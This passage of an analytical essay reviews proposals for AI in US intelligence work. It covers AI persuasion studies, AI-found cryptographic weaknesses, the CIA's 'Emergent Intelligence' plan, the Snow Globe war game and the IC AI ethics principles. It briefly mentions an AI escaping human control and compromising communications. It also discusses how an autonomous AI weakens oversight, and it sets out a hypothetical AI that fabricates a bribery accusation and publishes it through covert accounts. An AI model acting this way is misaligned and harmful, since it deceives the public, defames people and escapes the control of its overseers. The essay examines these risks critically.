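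The limit is weaker than the litter example suggests, because a service can combine signals. If it had three independent signals of espionage, each 98 percent accurate, the chance that a flagged person was an officer would rise from one in 1,000 after the first to about one in 22 after the second and 70 percent after the third. Real signals overlap, so the true gain would be smaller, but mass surveillance may still help a service decide whom to watch, even if it is a poor way to catch spies. Mulligan also quotes the columnist David Ignatius on permanent records of movement, which let a service find spies it never caught in the act.

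Officers can use AI to plan their own movements, but an opponent with the same tool might predict the plan. Mulligan therefore proposes including "independent, idiosyncratic, human judgment". By his argument, officers need to be unpredictable, which people are often bad at. Choosing at random among several good plans might work better.

### Whether AI can help an officer persuade

Case officers' work involves persuading people, and Mulligan thinks AI could help them do it. An officer might upload a source's social media posts and the cables about him to a secure LLM, then ask what to say, what to avoid and which objections to expect. In future, the officer might receive this advice during the meeting, through an earpiece or glasses. In March 2026, Mulligan wrote that the best models already rivalled people at persuasion in limited settings.

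Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities, soon had stronger evidence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments with 6,923 people who were not told whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. On British policy questions, AI moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, including four world champions. In another experiment, participants could give away part of a £1 bonus. Relative to a neutral chat, AI raised donations to Save the Children by about 21 pence per person, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers.

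The AI's advantage came mainly from the amount it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received coaching. This weakens the case for the earpiece, because an officer can only repeat advice as fast as he can talk.

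The coaching is also a fair test of Mulligan's idea of using an LLM to prepare. Over eight hours, 43 debaters practised against the AI, reviewed their old conversations and saw what it would have written in their place. Their persuasiveness rose by one point, which could easily be chance. However, they had no private file on the person they were talking to, which an officer would have.

The effects had also faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable. An intelligence source has to stay persuaded for years by someone he has come to know, despite the risk of prison or worse. The experiments used short text chats between strangers, so they provide little evidence about that kind of relationship.

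These findings may be more relevant to fabricators. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, false claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart. Case officers are more suspicious than survey volunteers, but a fabricator who offers forty detailed claims may still seem better to them than an honest source who offers three.

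### Why human sources might matter more

Mulligan gives three reasons to expect AI to make HUMINT more important.

**Cheap technical collection.** Only countries with space programmes used to have satellite images, but now anyone can buy them. As AI makes other technical collection cheap too, the United States will get less of an advantage over its rivals from it. Mulligan compares this to betting on horses. Gamblers with statistical models made fortunes in the 1980s, but now every serious gambler has the models, and the edge comes increasingly from instinct. He thinks human sources will provide a similar edge by revealing secrets such as a leader's intentions or the contents of a computer with no network connection. However, America's main rivals also have experienced human intelligence services. Cheap technical collection will also answer some questions that once needed a spy, making human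 sources less valuable for those questions.

If an adversary hides its important telephone calls among ten times as many convincing fakes, an eavesdropper hears every word but doesn't know which calls are real. A human source may know that a call took place without knowing what was said, so the source and the intercepts together are much more useful than either alone. This is probably Mulligan's best argument, but it depends on the service having tested its source, which services often do using intercepted calls and photographs. If many of those are fake, it becomes harder to tell which sources to trust.

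**Electronic security.** Deepfakes, convincing AI-made imitations of real people, give everyone a reason to trust electronic messages less. AI may also weaken encryption, and an AI system that had escaped human control might compromise telephones and email altogether. Meeting in person or leaving a physical message avoids these problems. Mulligan adds that as AI gets better at tailoring messages to each reader, people should discount any message that doesn't come in person, since they can't tell whether the facts or the rhetoric convinced them. This advice is hard to reconcile with his hopes for the earpiece, because if it works, a conversation in person can be tailored just as carefully.

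### The evidence on encryption

Mulligan's idea that AI might defeat encryption "at a theoretical level" was the most speculative part of his case when he wrote, but it soon became less speculative. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and a better attack on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

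The December findings were more serious. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the findings did not affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. They said they would move their own systems to these standards by the first half of 2027. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that US agencies had already said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

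This confirms Mulligan's premise that AI can find theoretical weaknesses in encryption, but it only partly supports his conclusion. The companies and the government recommend better encryption, and if the new standards hold, officers won't need to give up electronic messages for this reason. But new encryption cannot protect a message that an adversary has already copied, and a source may still be living in the same country when someone reads it. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports the National Security Agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later. A conversation in a park leaves no such copy unless someone records it.

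### Are the three arguments independent?

Mulligan claims that his three arguments are largely independent, so if one fails the others will probably survive. For example, he rightly says that disinformation could still make human sources more useful even if AI ended up strengthening encryption. The arguments about cheap collection and disinformation even compensate for each other's weaknesses to some extent, because the first is strongest if technical collection works well for everyone and the second is strongest if fakes ruin it.

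But all three arguments depend on officers and sources being able to meet or exchange messages without being caught, and his own account of surveillance gives reasons to doubt that they can. A shared weakness like this can matter a lot, as an example with invented numbers shows. If each argument has a 60 percent chance of being right and the three are fully independent, the chance that at least one is right is 94 percent. If there is also a 25 percent chance that surveillance makes contact with sources too dangerous, which would defeat all three, the chance that at least one is right can be no higher than 75 percent.

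Surveillance also increases the effort and risk of using each source, even where it doesn't make contact impossible. If a source's information is worth 10, and the effort and risk of getting it come to 6 on the same scale, a service should recruit him. If AI raises the value to 15 but raises the effort and risk to 18, it should not. Much of the risk falls on the source, for whom Mulligan says imprisonment is the mildest outcome if he is discovered.

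He partly answers this in his conclusion, where he says that his argument is compatible with a fall in the total amount of HUMINT, and even with AI-derived intelligence being better, because it concerns the value of one more piece of HUMINT. This is consistent, but it means HUMINT could become "more important" without more officers, sources or reports. He is also thinking of a future in which AI systems replace the people who have access to secrets, and he doesn't weigh the higher value of a source against the greater difficulty of reaching one. That difficulty will probably increase most in closed, heavily watched countries, where the United States has few other ways to learn what a leader intends.

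## The Directorate of Digital Innovation and the AI ethics principles

Two articles in the journal's December 2025 issue came from people close to the CIA's work on AI, including members of the Futures team in the Directorate of Digital Innovation (DDI), which was then responsible for the agency's digital and cyber technology. "Emergent Intelligence" is a long-range plan for remaking intelligence work around AI, and the companion article reports on a war game in which officers might learn to work with AI.

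### From Digital Innovation to Mission Systems

The DDI opened on 1 October 2015. The CIA (2015) announced it as the agency's first new directorate since 1963, part of a reorganisation meant to address more varied and urgent problems and very rapid technological change. FCW's *Inside the CIA's new Digital Directorate* (2015) listed its three main parts as a centre for open-source (publicly available) intelligence, a centre for cyber threats and operations, and the agency's information technology. Some of these groups were much older than the directorate. The CIA's *Directorate of Digital Innovation* traces the open-source work to a service that began monitoring foreign broadcasts in February 1941, before the CIA existed.

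Data and AI became one of the directorate's five priorities. In April 2025 its head, Juliane Gallina, told an interviewer that human-machine teaming guided every DDI mission (ExecutiveGov, 2025).

In a speech on 30 June 2026, which the agency published as *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026), John Ratcliffe said that the CIA had turned the DDI into the Directorate of Mission Systems. The new directorate concentrates on cybersecurity, data and infrastructure and has no offensive cyber or open-source duties. FedScoop's *CIA restructures tech, acquisition offices for the age of AI* reports that the offensive cyber work went to the Center for Cyber Intelligence, which the CIA had elevated to a mission center. Ratcliffe did not say where the open-source work had gone or what had happened to the Futures team. The team's plan for AI systems that influence foreign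 governments does not obviously fit a directorate that mostly manages data and networks.

### Emergent Intelligence

Intelligence agencies traditionally describe their work as a cycle: officers collect information, others translate or sort it, analysts judge what it means, and the agency sends the result to policymakers. Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025), in *Emergent Intelligence*, argue that this cycle is too slow for the amount of data now arriving. They want human-AI teams, in which people and AI systems share one task, to do every step at once. The teams would draw on a single pool of data, and what they learned would immediately change what they looked for next.

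Speeding up the process can let mistakes through, because people also use the pauses between steps to catch them. In the Norland example, an analyst had time to discover that the "multiple sources" on the reactor were one man. If the contact's claim had reached collectors, analysts and policymakers at the same time, some of them would probably have acted on it before she opened the newspaper article.

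The plan would also extend intelligence work beyond analysis for policymakers and into influence operations. Emergent Intelligence would "persistently shape adversary behavior" without direct confrontation, by making subtle interventions, watching the results and adjusting.

Grunspan and colleagues set out three phases. In the first, AI automates repetitive tasks and improves data accuracy, while officers spend less time collecting and processing information and more time checking the AI's output. The automated tasks are similar to the routine work that Borene wanted to hand over in 2020.

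In the second phase, AI becomes a collaborator. It combines different kinds of data and adapts as conditions change, while officers guide its hypotheses and work through scenarios with it. It would also "synthesize new data to fill gaps", which is worrying because gaps in intelligence are often created by an opponent. Grunspan and colleagues may only mean the kind of estimate statisticians often make for a missing monthly figure, using the months on either side. But if an opponent hides a week of troop movements, an estimate based on the surrounding weeks will show a normal week, which is what he wants the analyst to believe.

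By the third phase, AI is a "strategic partner" that monitors world events, develops strategies and "autonomously detects and exploits opportunities to influence adversarial behavior". Officers plan influence operations with it and focus on oversight, ethics, leadership and final decisions.

The teams would be largely self-directed, an idea that Grunspan and colleagues take from General Stanley McChrystal's "Team of Teams". They could act within their mission without referring decisions to superiors, and AI systems would manage the flow of information between teams. Relying on AI in this way makes oversight harder than the article suggests, because an officer supervising the AI would depend on it for much of what she knew about its work.

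The article contains no data, cost estimate, timetable or test. Grunspan and colleagues promise policymakers a "quantifiable advantage" but do not quantify it. They acknowledge that their ideas depend on substantial advances in AI, and they reasonably ask for research to begin, but they give no way to tell when one phase has succeeded well enough to start the next.

The first phase would be fairly easy to test. Two similar offices could answer the same questions, one with the new tools and one without, and graders could compare their speed and accuracy. Influence is much harder to measure. If a Norland minister resigned a month after an operation against him, the team might count it as a success even if he had resigned because he was ill.

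### The Snow Globe war game

The Futures team did run a small experiment with In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investment firm that the CIA helped found to get access to new technology. In-Q-Tel had built Snow Globe, a system that uses LLMs to play war games. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024), the paper that introduced Snow Globe, defines a war game broadly as a reality-based exercise in making decisions, which need not involve a war. Earlier software mostly handled games with a fixed set of moves. With an LLM, a player can propose any move in ordinary language, and the system can respond, play other characters and work out what happens next.

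*Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) first describes a trial with Mistral 7B, a small model run on In-Q-Tel's own equipment. Several players used it like a search engine to ask about current events. Its knowledge stopped in 2022, so it often disappointed them, and some became frustrated with the whole exercise. The team also tried to give each player a personal assistant based on a survey of preferences, but the assistants all behaved much alike.

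For the main game, in April 2025, the team switched to the much larger GPT-4o and wrote a user guide with sample prompts. Six people worked on a response to a geopolitical crisis among countries with invented names. They chose assistants from six ready-made personas:

- the Pacifist, which preferred the least aggressive course
- the Aggressor, which preferred the most aggressive
- the Tactician, which looked at immediate problems
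- the Strategist, which looked at long-term ones
- Detail Oriented, which gave specific plans
- Big Picture, which stressed overall goals

Brennan and colleagues found in the chat logs that players used the assistant in six ways: to orient themselves in the scenario, look up facts, get explanations, compare courses of action, organise information, and draft or polish text. Players rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average. Everyone who answered the survey said the assistant "seemed accurate", and three-quarters said it had suggested a course of action they had not considered. Half said it could handle ambiguous prompts, and the rest were neutral.

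These fractions don't fit six people, since three-quarters of six is four and a half. If players gave whole-number ratings, six players could not average exactly 4.25, but four could if their ratings added up to 17. So probably only four of the six answered. Depending on what the other two thought, the average for all six could have been anywhere from about 3.2 to 4.5.

The more serious problem is that everyone played with an AI assistant, so the game can't show whether the assistants improved the players' plans or whether an hour with a search engine would have produced the same new ideas. A better test would randomly give some players an assistant and others a search engine, then have experts grade the plans without knowing which tool each player had used.

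Asking players to judge accuracy is also strange when the world is partly fictional. Brennan and colleagues argue that LLMs' tendency to invent plausible details is a benefit in war games, because the system has to fill in details about countries that don't exist. This makes sense for a game, but an invented detail about an imaginary country is hard to get wrong, so the players' impressions are little evidence that the assistant would be reliable about a real one.

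One player, who had much more experience writing prompts than the others, varied the prompts more, worked harder to refine the output, and was the only one to ask the assistant for its sources and reasoning. Brennan and colleagues take this as a sign that officers will use AI differently as their skills improve, which fits Malphurs's view that access without training is not enough. The other five players never asked for sources or reasoning, which also suggests how easily automation bias could arise.

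The most useful finding for future games may have come from the earlier testing. Mistral 7B often leaned towards diplomatic negotiation even when its persona called for something else, and GPT-3.5 did so less. A planner who rehearsed a crisis against such a model might face an enemy more willing to negotiate than its persona should be. Before relying on a simulated opponent, the team would need to check whether the opponent's behaviour came from the persona, the model or the scenario.

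Brennan and colleagues said their next game would add declassified documents and synthetic intelligence reports, but they do not appear to have published any results from it.

### What the CIA says it is doing

CIA officials have described more immediate uses of AI than the Futures team did. In a speech on 9 April 2026, covered in Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, Deputy Director Michael Ellis said that the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. The coverage omits the report's subject, how much of it people rewrote and whether any policymaker relied on it, so the milestone is hard to interpret.

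Ellis also announced AI "coworkers" that the CIA plans to build into analysts' software over the coming years. They would flag trends, edit drafts and compare them with tradecraft standards. He said the AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts" but would help draft key judgments, which are the main conclusions of an intelligence paper. Deciding on those judgments is a large part of an analyst's thinking, and whether analysts still do it themselves may depend largely on whether they write down their own views before seeing the AI's version.

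Ellis expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents and the agency will treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner". This resembles the third phase of Emergent Intelligence, though Ellis described faster intelligence work on a larger scale rather than AI that runs influence operations. Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* reports that people would still be involved in the AI coworkers' work.

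The speech came during a dispute over who sets the limits on government AI. Anthropic had refused to loosen its restrictions on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump had ordered federal agencies to phase out the company's products. Ellis did not name Anthropic, but he said the CIA "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to constrain it and that it would use several suppliers. If the CIA can always turn to another supplier, the limits on its use of AI will have to come mainly from the law and the government's own rules.

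In his June speech, Ratcliffe said that "only people can decide which path to follow". He also said that acquiring a new technology for the whole agency used to take up to 24 months, followed by at least nine more for a security assessment. The CIA now aims to complete most acquisitions within six months, and had made nearly 400 in that time. Ellis spoke again on 8 September, and MeriTalk reported his view that the CIA needs a more technology-focused workforce to compete with China as AI speeds up cyber operations.

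### The six principles and their present status

The IC has had its own rules for AI since 2020. Ratcliffe was then director of national intelligence, and in the ODNI release of 23 July that announced them he said that the IC could not lead in technology without acting on its ethical implications. His 2026 speech did not mention them. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community* has six headings:

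| Principle | What the agencies commit to |
|---|---|
| Respect the Law and Act with Integrity | Follow the law and the policies that protect privacy and civil liberties, and respect human dignity, rights and freedoms |
| Transparent and Accountable | Be suitably open with the public and with customers about AI, as far as security allows, and make clear who is responsible for its use and results |
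| Objective and Equitable | Take active steps to find and reduce bias |
| Human-Centered Development and Use | Temper the technology's guidance with human judgment, especially where an action could take away constitutional rights or interfere with civil liberties |
| Secure and Resilient | Make AI as reliable, secure and accurate as possible, and guard against adversaries' influence |
| Informed by Science and Technology | Use research and good practice from inside and outside government |

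"Customers" here means the people who receive intelligence, such as policymakers.

The accompanying *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* (2020) turns these commitments into questions for people who buy, build or use AI. The questions cover a system's whole life, from whether anyone needs it to who may switch it off. The introduction says that the framework is "not a checklist" and that parts of it may not apply in every case. But it requires agencies to test every system for accuracy, in a setting that controls for foreseeable risks, before they deploy it.

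The principles still appear to be in force in December 2026. ODNI's *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community* now carries a notice that the website is an archive, but the notice applies to the whole site and does not withdraw the principles. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *AI Ethics* page still lists both documents. The principles also have some support in statute. According to PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*, the director of national intelligence must issue AI policies for the IC that follow ODNI's ethics guidance.

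Later documents mostly add officials and procedures. ODNI's *ICD 505* provides for a chief AI officer in each agency and a council of these officers that deals with strategy, governance and risk. ODNI signed the directive on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration. It later kept the directive, with technical amendments to reflect new executive orders, according to the amended text. A separate standard, signed in December 2024, sets out how analysts must cite public and commercial data, including data from AI-powered services, according to Federal News Network.

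It is less clear how much of the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) still applies. President Biden issued this memorandum on AI in national security under an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, but the IC's page still lists a related framework on governance and risk.

### Human judgment and an AI that acts

Neither of the December 2025 articles cites the principles, although Gleeson cited the framework in the journal two years earlier. Grunspan and colleagues write about ethical governance and legal standards only in general terms, and the war-game article does not discuss ethics.

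Suppose a third-phase system reads Norland's newspapers and intercepted messages and detects that the defence minister blames the energy minister for delays at the Varda reactor. It writes a story accusing the energy minister of taking bribes and publishes it through accounts the CIA secretly controls.

The human-judgment principle is probably satisfied if an officer reads and approves the story before publication. It is not satisfied if she learns of the story from a weekly summary, because by then the minister may already be in prison. The principle's requirements are less clear if she approved the general aim of slowing the reactor six months ago and left the methods to the AI. Its phrase "technological guidance" suggests that AI advises and a person decides. But the framework makes the degree of human involvement depend on the risk, and one of its questions is at what points, "if any",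 a person must take part in the decision.

Grunspan and colleagues could mean any of these arrangements. They leave final decisions to people, which suggests that people approve actions in advance, but an AI that waits for approval each time does not exploit opportunities autonomously.

Even approval in advance may not ensure real human judgment. If a system proposes 200 actions a day and five officers divide them equally, each officer has 12 minutes per action in an eight-hour day. At 2,000 actions, each has little more than a minute, which is hardly enough to find out whether the minister took a bribe. A team that wanted real judgment would have to limit proposals to the number its officers could examine, and so give up some of the speed the plan is meant to provide.

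The principle's strongest wording concerns constitutional rights and civil liberties, which will rarely protect a foreign minister in his own country. That wording might matter more if Americans read the story online. Other laws would also apply, since the United States generally treats secret attempts to influence politics abroad as covert action, which the president must approve in a written finding and report to Congress. The principles do not replace such laws, and "Emergent Intelligence" does not explain how self-directed teams would comply with them.

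The AI could also distort the CIA's analysis. A CIA analyst in another office might read the story about the bribe and report that Norland's government was in crisis. The AI might then treat her report as evidence that its operation was working. One of the framework's questions on testing is whether a system's outcomes "cause an inappropriate feedback loop", and a system that both influences events and reports on them seems especially likely to create one.

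### Transparency and testing

The war game is more transparent. In-Q-Tel has published Snow Globe's design and source code, and Brennan and colleagues name the models they used and describe what went wrong in the first trial. But they do not say how many people answered the survey or provide the full questionnaire or chat logs. They also took their definition of human-AI teaming from GPT-4o. An endnote discloses this, in line with the framework's question about marking AI output, but readers cannot look up the conversation to check whether the definition has any basis.

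An unclassified game is a sensible place to begin testing, because a bad answer in it harms nobody. The framework's testing rule applies to systems that an agency is about to deploy, so a research game did not break it. But the game would not satisfy the rule, because nobody measured the accuracy of the answers. The players only reported whether the answers seemed accurate.

The CIA will soon need to measure its AI coworkers in that way. The agency can buy faster and still test carefully if it has mainly cut paperwork and waiting. But Ratcliffe did not say what had happened to the nine-month security assessment, or whether the six months include accuracy tests.

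Ellis's plan for the coworkers to compare drafts with tradecraft standards raises a further problem if the same model also helps write the drafts. One question in the framework is how someone "independently verified" the results. A model that wrongly treats the Norland contact and the newspaper as separate sources when it drafts a judgment is likely to make the same mistake when it checks the draft. Planting errors in both the model's drafts and an analyst's would show whether the model misses more of them in its own.
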